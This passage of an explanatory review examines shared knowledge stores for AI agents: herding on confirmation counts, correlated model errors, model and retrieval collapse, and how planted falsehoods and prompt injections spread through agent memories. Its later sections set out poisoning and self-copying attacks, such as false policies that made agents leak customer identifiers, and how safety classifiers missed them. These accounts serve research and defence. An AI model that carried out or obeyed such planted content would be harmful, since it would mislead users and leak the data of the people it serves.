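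The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment on herding in which an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents supported each answer. The experimenters had invented both the agents and the numbers. In the new version, agents discussed the question with one another, and the tested agent had to infer their opinions from what they said. The herd effect disappeared in some configurations, and overall the odds that the agent would change its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original design as in the new one.

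This criticism applies only partly to the Music Lab experiment, which appeared a month later. Its counts came from real choices by earlier agents, so the interaction was genuine. But the models may well have recognised a famous study, which weakens any claim that they behave like people or unlike them. That comparison matters less for stores, since an agent that follows a count because it recognises the experiment still follows the count. *The PIMMUR Principles* also explicitly excludes studies of how groups of machines behave.

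The discussion design also resembles a store less than the original design did. A store that displays "confirmed by 12 agents" shows readers only a total, much as the original experiment did. Agents may follow the crowd less when they read other agents' reasons instead, which would favour storing reasons with each confirmation. But the redesign changed several things at once, so it can't show that the reasons made the difference.

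### Different models, similar mistakes

A store's operator might seek independent confirmation from a different company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Across 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

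Models made mistakes that were more alike when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

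Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence, as an example with invented accuracy figures shows. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and they agree on an answer. If their errors are independent, the agreed answer is wrong about 2% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, that rises to about 4%. Models also tend to fail on the same hard questions. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, the error rate rises to about 8%. The second opinion is still useful, since one model alone would be wrong 20% of the time, but the error rate is four times what it would be if the errors were independent.

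Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority did not always choose that answer. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from including weaker models rather than from shared errors.

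Shared errors affect checking as well as voting. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with the grader's own. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever it matched their own. A strong agent that reviews a weaker agent's records from memory is likely to miss the errors they share.

### When a confirmation is evidence

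Some knowledge bases, including Mozilla.ai's cq, let agents confirm records that others have written. A confirmation is evidence for a record to the extent that it would have been less likely if the record were false. Its strength is the probability of the confirmation if the record is true, divided by its probability if the record is false. Multiplying the previous odds that the record is true by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the confirmation only repeats the record and should not change the odds.

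The table applies this to the claim that the billing service needs a 30-second timeout. The probabilities are invented.

| What the confirming agent did | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the existing records and agreed | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Made a call with a 30-second limit, which succeeded | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Made several calls with a two-second limit, which all failed | 90% | 5% | 18 |

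The successful call in the second row is the easiest to misjudge. A call with a long limit succeeds whether or not the limit is necessary, so it doesn't test the claim, even though "confirmed in use" sounds like solid support because the agent took a real action that worked. To test the claim, an agent has to try something that should fail if the claim is true and work if it is false.

Several good tests can still amount to one observation. If five agents make two-second calls during the same restart, all five will fail for the same reason. If ten agents check a record against the same out-of-date manual, together they have confirmed once what the manual contains. It is more useful to count separate observations, which requires tracing each confirmation to its original source. An answer from a model that has not seen the record is stronger evidence than a repetition of the record but weaker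 than a test, and it is worth less on questions where models tend to share a misconception.

Ranking records by confirmations adds another problem, because a record's count depends on how many agents read it as well as on how good it is. Suppose 5% of readers confirm whatever they read. A false record that 1,000 agents have read will have 50 confirmations, while a correct one that 20 agents have read and four have carefully tested will have four. The store then ranks the false record first, where it gains more readers. The strong-influence condition of the Music Lab experiment worked the same way, with songs instead of records.

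Objections matter as much as confirmations. In the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues analysed, a later person can learn nothing more from the earlier decisions than the number of people who adopted minus the number who rejected. A store that counts only confirmations can't calculate this difference. A larger difference isn't always stronger evidence, because a lead of two is enough to start a cascade, and a lead of 200 then carries no more information than a lead of two.

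Listing records in random order would not be enough to prevent herding, since the agents in the weak-influence worlds followed the counts too. Banerjee found that a group can do better if the first few people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. For a store, this would mean asking the first few agents that check a record to run their own tests before they see its confirmations. Asking every agent to do this would waste the time that a shared store is meant to save, but a few independent tests of a new record would give later agents better evidence than a count of confirmations that only repeat earlier ones.

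## How answers lose variety

Agents that copy one another also end up giving similar answers, whether or not those answers are true. Researchers first studied this loss of variety in models trained on the output of earlier models.

### Model collapse in training

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the results, so a face that came up three times now has a 30% chance. Any given face has a 16% chance of never appearing in ten rolls, and there is a 73% chance that at least one face is missing. A missing face gets a weight of zero and cannot return. If the person keeps rolling and reweighting, more faces disappear until the die always lands on the same one.

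The number of rolls determines how fast this happens. With D rolls in each round, the chance that two rolls of the die differ shrinks by a fraction 1/D per round on average. For a fair die, this chance starts at 83% and falls to about 29% after ten rounds of ten rolls, but it stays above 82% after ten rounds of 1,000 rolls. The face that survives is random, although a face that starts with more weight is more likely to survive.

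*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in generative models, calls it model collapse, and divides it into two stages. In the early stage, a model loses rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Small samples are the main cause, but a model can also drift because it is too simple to represent the data or was fitted imperfectly in training.

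Researchers trained the small language model OPT-125m on Wikipedia text and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. The later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but only slightly worse when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

### Why keeping the original data helps

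Developers rarely throw away their old data when they train a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping it makes a difference. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model generating stories to train the next. Error on test stories rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals. Generating more stories in each generation without keeping the originals slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it.

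A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Each generation fits a straight line to data and then produces new data with random noise. If the new data replace the old, each generation adds about the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i is 1/i of the total, and the squared error it adds is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations there are, so the total error stays bounded.

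A model can lose rare cases even when its average error is limited. In a test with photographs of faces, models trained on accumulated data still generated faces that differed in the main ways, such as gender, but stopped generating details such as glasses.

By 2025, part of the disagreement was about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Researchers had disagreed even about an image model whose error doubled and then levelled off, because one group counted any increase as collapse and another counted only an increase without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that catastrophic failure is unlikely if real data remain in the training set, but that models will lose some rare material. They could not say how much or how quickly.

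Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that it can keep a model close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the model meets certain standard conditions, such as smoothness. They also constructed models that break these conditions and collapse quickly even with all the original data present.

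Researchers still disagree about how fast variety collapses. Liu and Han traced some of the fastest losses to a software setting in *Break Step* (2026). A language model picks each word partly at random, using random numbers set by a starting value called a seed. If developers gave one popular program a single seed, it used the same random numbers for every request in a batch, and reusing the seed repeated those numbers in every generation of the model. The model kept choosing the same phrases, and training made them more likely each time.

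When requests reused the same seed, the share of four-word sequences that were unique in one model's output fell from 98% to 15% in three generations, but it stayed above 99% when each request had its own seed. Without the repeated seed, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, and three became incoherent even though their wording remained varied. Liu and Han found signs of a repeated seed in data released with one published study of model collapse. Some of the dramatic results may make variety seem to disappear faster than it does, but changing the seed does not make repeated training on generated text safe.

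Developers now use a lot of synthetic training text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models. Given enough data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text as models trained on ordinary web text alone, and did so 5 to 10 times faster. Models trained only on generated textbooks did noticeably worse. *It's All Training* (2026) trains small models entirely on synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its 600-million-parameter model scored within five percentage points of a similar-sized competitor trained on far more text. Both projects show that generated text can be useful when it draws on outside sources, but they trained on it for only one round, so they don't show that the process can be repeated indefinitely.

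### Collapse without retraining

An append-only store also accumulates data, but this protects variety less because an agent reads only a few records at a time. The original documents can remain in the store but stop appearing in search results.

Druck and Smith studied whether a model's answers lose variety when it retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers, an outcome they call RAG collapse. They tested OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models on 1,019 questions. Most of the questions asked the model to compare named things, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The rest were general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

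For each question, the researchers collected web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, the model answered the question ten times from its current sources, and the researchers had it expand one or more of the answers into online articles. They used these articles in three ways:

- In Replace All, ten new articles replaced all the sources after each round, for ten rounds.
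- In Replace One, a single new article replaced one original source in each round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, one new article joined a growing pool in each round, for up to 30 rounds. Nothing left the pool, and an embedding search chose the ten passages that the model read.

The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. They counted a general question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged that every pair of answers in a sample said the same thing. The table shows how many questions had collapsed answers in the first round, when the model had only the original sources, and in the last round.

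| Design | Model | Comparison questions, first round | Comparison questions, last round | General questions, first round | General questions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
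| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse, compared with about 8% that already met the definition of collapse in the first round. In control runs that added none of the model's articles, the answers showed only their usual random variation and did not collapse.

The Search design is the closest to an append-only store, and about three-quarters of its simulations collapsed even though every original page stayed in the pool. The model's own articles also made up a larger share of the search results than of the pool. Keeping the original data while adding new data therefore protects against collapse much less in retrieval than in training.

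Chance had a large effect on which names survived. In one simulation of the question about Twitch streamers, every answer named the same people by the fifth round. xQc, who had appeared in half of the first answers, was in every answer by then, while Ninja, who had appeared often, was in none. When the researchers ran the simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time. In another simulation, the game Half-Life appeared in all ten of the first answers about the best video games and in none of the last ten. Across the experiments, names that began in few answers dropped out most often, but even names that began in every answer disappeared about 7% to 10% of the time.

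### Why one article has so much influence

In the experiment, replacing one source instead of all of them made surprisingly little difference to how much variety the answers lost. After one article by GPT-5.2 Chat replaced a source, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after the model's articles replaced every source. For general questions, the figures were 51% and 65%, although many of those questions had met the definition of collapse from the start.

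The model relied heavily on that one article, citing it at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-written and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written. AI authorship in general was therefore not the main reason. Almost 40% of the original pages were probably AI-written, yet few questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were added.

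Differences in rated quality do not fully explain why the model's articles were cited more often. GPT-5.2 rated every source on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy and how directly it answered the question, and the model's own articles scored higher on most of them. But when Druck and Smith compared only the sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the original pages. In an analysis that adjusted for all eight ratings, an article's citation rate was about 26 percentage points higher if the model had written it.

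This is good evidence that the ratings don't explain the preference, but the cause of the preference is uncertain. The model may favour its own writing style, or it may favour articles that agree with how it would answer anyway. The article also began as an answer to the exact test question and combined material from all the other sources, an advantage that ratings from 1 to 5 may not fully capture. In early trials, answers collapsed faster when the search returned longer passages, which suggests that having a complete answer in one place matters.

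The researchers have not tested the model with an article that a different model wrote from the same sources, so their results don't show how much of the preference would remain in a store with several kinds of agent. If the advantage comes mainly from a complete, direct answer, another agent's note could have much the same effect.

### What the simulations leave out

None of the simulations added new human writing to the pool. On the web, people keep publishing reviews, rankings and opinions, and some of these would compete with the model's articles. The pools were also small. If one began with ten pages, the model's articles would outnumber the originals well before the thirtieth round. A popular question on the web may have thousands of relevant pages, and people don't publish an article every time an AI system answers it. The collapse rates therefore show what can happen when a model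 keeps reading its own work, but they don't measure how often it happens now.

The researchers left out questions with a single right answer, such as which players a sports team drafted in a given year, because their answers should already agree. The simulations therefore measure lost variety and provide very little evidence about whether answers became false. Most questions were simulated only once, so the overall rates are more reliable than the outcome for any single question.

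Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI systems choose the names they mention. They released the raw data, and the control run makes random variation an unlikely explanation for the results. A test by researchers without that interest, using newer models and a steady supply of human writing, would still be valuable.

### Several models with one database

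*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models keep one another's answers varied. It used three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models shared a database that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, seven positive, seven neutral and six negative.

At each step, every model wrote 40 sentences about Bitcoin's future, reading a random half of the database before each one. One of the 40 sentences from each model then went into the database. The researchers removed nothing, but after 60 steps about 90% of the posts were synthetic.

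To measure how far the models differed, the researchers converted each sentence into an embedding and averaged the 40 embeddings from each model. They then took the square root of the sum of the squared distances between every pair of averages. This number fell from just over 20 to about 5. Each model's own sentences also became more alike.

At the first step, Meta's model predicted that the price would stay near $30,000 while markets waited for a decision on interest rates. DeepSeek's model named PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla as companies adopting cryptocurrency. By the last step, all three models predicted growing adoption, influenced by institutions and regulators, with some risk from volatility and security problems. The final sentences no longer contained a price or a company that a reader could check, though they were not obviously false.

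Wang and colleagues supported the experiment with a theoretical model. Each writer in the model has its own probabilities of choosing each of a fixed set of positions, such as optimism and pessimism. At each step, it reads a sample of everyone's past statements and shifts its probabilities towards what it has read. Because all the writers learn from the same pool, the expected difference between any two shrinks to about 37% of its previous size at each step. After five steps, less than 1% of the original difference remains on average.

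This calculation explains why writers become more alike, but not why they would all settle on one position. Two writers could converge on the same mix of 50% optimism and 50% pessimism and keep it indefinitely. The proof is also only a sketch. It assumes that the pool starts with no human posts, and it treats an average difference of zero as proof that the writers are identical, although positive and negative differences could cancel out. The conclusion still seems plausible because the writers read increasingly large samples from the same pool, which should shrink the random differences between them.

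In the experiment with real models, however, each model read about ten posts at the start and about 100 at the end. Larger samples from one pool tend to resemble each other more, so the answers might have become more alike even if people had written every post. A comparison with a fixed number of posts, or with new human posts, would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of AI-written posts. The experiment also covered only one question.

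### One model or several

In the RAG collapse results, one model reads its own articles. Several models read one another's writing in the Bitcoin experiment and in the earlier simulation, where five models added answers to a common store and their answers eventually stopped changing. Together, these results suggest that using different models does not by itself preserve variety in a shared store. Neither experiment with several models compared a mixed store with a single-model store, so they do not show whether mixing models slows the loss of variety.

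Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared training one copy of a small model with training two, four or 16. They divided the same total amount of Wikipedia text among the copies in each case, so each copy learned from different material. In each of the next ten rounds, they pooled the copies' output and divided it among them as new training data. The single model was best for the first few rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, four copies best predicted the original kind of text. Sixteen copies began poorly, because each had so little data, but improved over time.

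This result gives some reason to value variety among models, but it measures how well they predict text, not how many different answers they give. The copies also received separate shares of the data in each round, which may have helped them. Agents that use the same search engine often lack this separation because they receive the same top results.

The number of models may matter less than whether outside information can reach them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) mathematically analyzes models that train on one another's output. It finds that errors stay under control if every model learns, directly or through other models, from a stable source, such as a collection of real data that never changes. A model is at risk if it learns from others that have no such link to a stable source. The theory does not cover retrieval, but it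 is also worth checking whether agents that use a knowledge base can still reach the original documents or only other agents' accounts of them.

### When lost variety does harm

Agreement is not a problem when the answers are correct. If 100 agents all name Paris as the capital of France, adding a few answers that name Lyon would increase variety but make the knowledge base worse. On questions of taste or judgment, losing variety does harm even if every remaining answer is reasonable. Someone who asks for good restaurants may never hear of one that early answers happened to omit, and its owner may lose customers as a result.

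On questions of fact, the main danger is that errors become harder to notice. Suppose an agent searches for the billing service's timeout and finds three notes that wrongly give 30 seconds and a fourth that recorded normal replies in under a second. The fourth note gives the agent a reason to run a test. If another copy of the 30-second claim replaces the fourth note in the results, all four notes give the wrong timeout, and the agent no longer sees any sign of a conflict.

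The experiment with invented facts showed that a dissenting record doesn't guarantee a correction. Such a record helps most if agents check the facts when records conflict, instead of accepting whichever claim appears most often.

Asking the same question several times can also fail as a test once answers have lost variety. After a collapse, the answers agree every time, so a store full of copies looks the same as one with a real consensus. Repeating the question with agent-written records excluded from the search can help tell the two apart. If the original documents support several answers but the full store produces only one, the agreement probably comes from the loop.

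## How planted content spreads through a store

An attacker can start a contamination loop by planting a record that contains a falsehood or an instruction. A planted falsehood misleads an agent that is still trying to do its own job. For example, a false note about a supplier's bank account could lead a bookkeeping agent to pay the wrong person. A planted instruction gives the agent a different job, such as sending the company's list of suppliers to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the retrieved text together and doesn't reliably tell them apart.

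A false rule falls between a false fact and an instruction. If a document wrongly states that company policy requires customer numbers in every report, an agent may accept this as a fact about the policy and then follow it. *SMSR* (2026), a proposed defence for agent memory, treats all stored experience as instructions in this sense, because agents model their behaviour on the examples they retrieve.

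### What a store adds to an attack

A store lets planted text outlast the session in which an agent first read it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical case from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a firm as the official provider of emergency travel bookings, and saves this as a fact. A month later, when neither the user nor the assistant has any reason to think of the web page, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm.

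If the store is shared, the record can also reach people who were not involved in the attack. Honest users can already contaminate one another's results this way, and an attacker can do it deliberately. *SMSR* points out that agents need to write to their memory for it to be useful, and that an attacker can exploit the same ability.

Agents can then copy the content into new records, which carry the agent's name instead of the attacker's. The copies may also look more harmless than the original. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of toxic or adversarial text could pass standard detectors while keeping a hostile framing that influenced later output. They call this memory laundering.

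### From false documents to self-copying text

The early attacks used false documents. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PoisonedRAG study steered more than 90% of a system's outputs with as few as five planted documents. A large store offers little protection, because the planted documents only have to outrank the others for one question.

AgentPoison (2024) extended the idea to agents' memories and knowledge bases. Its planted records took effect when a query contained a hidden trigger, but the attacker needed access to the search's embedding model. MINJA removed that requirement. The attacker was an ordinary user sending ordinary-looking queries, and the agent itself wrote the harmful records. TechRadar reports that, in tests on three models that are now old, more than 95% of attempts got a record into memory and more than 70% later produced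 the intended harm. It also cites a warning from a later study of health-record agents that MINJA's figures came from idealised conditions.

Researchers have written text that makes an agent reproduce it. Prompt Infection (2024) passed this text directly between agents. Morris II spread through email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing replies. A poisoned message made the assistant include the same text in its reply, which the recipient's assistant then stored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the Morris II test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The messages leaked private information to other people in the chain, which is less useful to an attacker than receiving it directly.

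Self-copying text can enter whatever an agent writes next, on any subject. Agents copy an honest error, such as the false note about the billing service, only when they have a reason to write about its subject.

### What newer models resist

Models have become much harder to hijack with planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The company then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, so a system that has withstood human testers may still be quite vulnerable.

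By October 2026, OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A planted record is an indirect injection because it reaches the agent in outside material. At 97.13% robustness, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but someone who can write to a store can usually try more than once. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The company also advises developers to assume that somebody will eventually mislead an agent, and to limit what it can do for that reason.

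Planted text can enter the store even when the model resists the attack. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of poisoned agent memories, GPT-5.6 Luna had an injection success rate of 96% to 100%, depending on the memory system, but an attack success rate of only 4% to 26%. In a shared store, a record that a strong model ignores might still mislead a weaker model that retrieves it later.

### How far planted text travels between agents

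*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured spread in the most detail, although its agents had no common store. Each simulated user had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants were connected only by the files their users exchanged. The researchers planted text in one file. An assistant that read it might remember the attacker's goal and later write it into a file for someone else. The goals ranged from planting a harmless false memory about the user's favourite soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

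The researchers ran 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants. A hop is one successful transmission, starting with the planted file's first victim.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
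| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the goal spread to 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. Assistants infected early passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. As with false records in an append-only store, spread continues when this number is above one. A few widely read files caused much of the spread. In one run, a single file led to 22 of the 30 infections, some of them 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have stopped that outbreak, because the assistant could have read an infected file again.

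These results depend on considerable help from the attacker. In the main version of the attack, assistants sent their new files through the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text. Without the server, the text lost detail each time an assistant summarised or paraphrased it. An organisation that restricts where its agents can send data would block the main version. Developing the attack for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also took 4,002 trial jobs.

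*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring, concluding that the risk is real but currently limited. The researchers put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them a set of beliefs to spread by message. They counted an agent as infected if it advocated those beliefs in its own memory file. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions gave nearly complete protection.

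Neither experiment follows a planted record through a store that every agent searches. A record could spread faster there, since it can reach all the agents without anyone forwarding it. But the store's operator can also delete it for everyone at once, which is impossible with files scattered across many people's computers.

### One false policy in a shared store

Training a model to resist planted instructions may do little against a falsehood that reads like ordinary company policy. Ahad and colleagues tested this with three agents that worked together on reports. One retrieved policies, one summarised what they required, and one wrote the final report. All three searched the same store, and their outputs were added to it after each session.

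The store began with 90 genuine documents. The researchers added 70 false policies, one at a time, to see whether each would make the agents include an identifier they were supposed to leave out, such as a customer or patient number. An attacker would need only permission to upload a document.

The researchers measured the share of the agents' outputs that contained the forbidden identifier, with and without the false policy. The policy raised this share by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points across five fairly small open models. These averages exclude five policies that had no measurable effect because, according to the researchers, the agents already included identifiers so often that the share couldn't rise.

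The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the detection method. An exact text search found the identifier in 19% of outputs, while an AI judge found it in 88%. The researchers explain that many outputs included the identifier without using its usual name. Such an output would still be a breach if it gave a real customer's number under another label, but perhaps not if it only mentioned that such numbers exist.

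The harm also lasted. With 14 of the most effective planted policies, the share of outputs free of the identifier fell to 19% of its starting value within five sessions and was still at that level after 20 sessions. Without a planted policy, that share rose slightly. The agents' own outputs may have reinforced the false rule after entering the store, but the experiment can't show how much this loop contributed because it never kept the outputs out while leaving the policy in.

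#### What the safety classifiers missed

Four safety classifiers, models that look for harmful text, checked the documents and outputs at several points. The paper's abstract reports no detections by any of them, but the detailed results show that two flagged some text. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the final outputs and 14% of the policies on arrival. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged nothing.

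All four detectors caught all ten records that imitated the MINJA and AgentPoison attacks, so they could recognise more obvious poisoning. When five of the false policies were rewritten as bare commands, WildGuard caught four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian caught only one each. The policy wording therefore explains only part of what those two missed, since they also missed most of the bare commands.

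#### Why the model got the blame

The paper's title refers to what happens after someone notices the harm. The researchers applied three existing methods for diagnosing agent failures to 64 failures caused by the planted policy. One method, the only one mentioned in the abstract, wrongly attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third gave ambiguous results that pointed towards the memory in all 64 cases.

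Ahad and colleagues argue that a company would respond by retraining the model, see the problem return, and retrain again. This is plausible, because a new model would retrieve the same policy, but they did not observe any company doing it. They also offer a proof that an investigator cannot tell a poisoned memory from a badly trained model using records of an agent's sessions. In practice, however, one of the models cited the planted policy in its reasoning in 59 of 65 cases, and in those cases an investigator who read the reasoning would have known which document to check.

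#### The defences that worked

The researchers tested three defences of their own:

- After harm occurred, they removed one record at a time, starting with those retrieved most often, and ran the agents again until the harm stopped. This found the planted policy in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.
- They looked for documents that the search returned for unusually different queries. This separated the planted policies from the genuine documents perfectly, but none of the genuine documents had such broad reach. A real company's style guide might well have it.
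- They labelled uploaded documents as external and removed directions about which data to include before agents read them. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks.

If an agent summarises an external document, the store treats the summary as internal, so the false rule returns without its label. In three cases, one model also kept producing patient identifiers after the original policy was gone. The researchers attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store.

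Two earlier defences did worse. One tracked which documents were external, but only within a session, and lost that information in 92% of tests when a new session began. The other, A-MemGuard, blocked eight of ten legitimate documents and missed half of the planted ones.

### Real incidents and demonstrations

Some attempts to poison agents have happened outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation that found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning AI assistants' memories over a 60-day period. They later describe these companies as caught in a cycle of pointless retraining, although by their own first account the companies were the attackers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed them.

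Security researchers have also demonstrated attacks on products in use. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data without the user doing anything. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that in September 2026 the security company Zenity Labs disclosed flaws in Salesforce's agents that let someone plant text through a sales enquiry form and steal customer records. Salesforce had fixed the flaws before they were disclosed. A public form is easy to overlook as a way into a store because the people who fill it in don't appear to be writing to a knowledge base.

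Self-copying text has also worked in a real product. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which Microsoft's Copilot copied hidden instructions from a source document into a new one. The new document could then pass them on without the original. OpenAI also found self-copying injections while training its models. Cross notes that OpenAI's examples showed one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents, and that the company saw no effects outside simulations. None of these reports describes planted text spreading by itself from agent to agent in ordinary use.

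### Which defences also catch honest errors

Defences against planted instructions mostly don't help with honest errors. Training an agent to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't protect it from the note about the 30-second timeout, because that note contains no commands. Restricting write access keeps outsiders from adding to a store, but the agent that misread the failed call was authorised to write. Blocking connections to unknown servers would not have stopped the note from spreading either.

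Forcepoint suggests giving a memory a higher risk score if it contains language meant to shape future behaviour. This could also catch honest notes that read like orders, such as the over-broad ones in which Claude models recorded that a user never wanted to confirm anything. It would miss a false statement of fact, whoever wrote it.

Checking a record against a source outside the store works on both honest and planted errors. A test call would disprove the timeout note, and checking the company's official rules would expose a false policy. Limiting an agent's powers also helps with both. An agent that needs approval to send payments can't send a mistaken one on its own, whether an attacker or a colleague misled it. Majority agreement fails when honest copies of an error outnumber correct records, and it also fails against an attacker who can plant several records at once.

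Removing records and rerunning the task doesn't depend on who wrote them or why, so it could in principle find an honest error too. But the version Ahad and colleagues tested removes only one record at a time. If four notes give the wrong timeout, removing any one leaves three, and the agent would probably make the same mistake.

Deleting every copy may be enough to fix an honest error, though the error can return if another agent misreads a failed call. An attacker can plant the record again, so the operator also has to find out how the attacker got it into the store.

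## The open web as a shared store

Researchers built or controlled most of the stores described so far, but nobody controls the web, so the evidence about it is mostly counts and individual cases. A contamination loop continues there only if a person or an agent publishes an AI system's answer where other systems can find it. There is good evidence that AI systems retrieve a lot of AI-written text, some evidence that they repeat errors from it, and very little evidence about what happens to their answers afterward.

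### How many of the cited pages AI wrote

Druck and Smith, who ran the RAG collapse simulations, cite an earlier estimate by their firm, Graphite, that AI now writes about as many new online articles as people do. They also used the detector GPTZero to check the pages that ChatGPT cited in answers to their test questions. It classified 38.9% of those pages as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

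Graphite has a commercial interest in AI search, but researchers at Northwestern University have produced an independent estimate. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

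| Questions | System | Cited pages classified as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of products, brands or places | ChatGPT, January 2026 | 41.1% |
| Comparisons of products, brands or places | ChatGPT, June 2026 | 45.8% |
| General questions | ChatGPT, January 2026 | 20.6% |
| General questions | ChatGPT, June 2026 | 27.5% |
| Politics, health and the environment | Copilot | 27.8% |
| Politics, health and the environment | Gemini | 14.7% |
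| Politics, health and the environment | Perplexity | 9.4% |
| Politics, health and the environment | ChatGPT | 7.3% |

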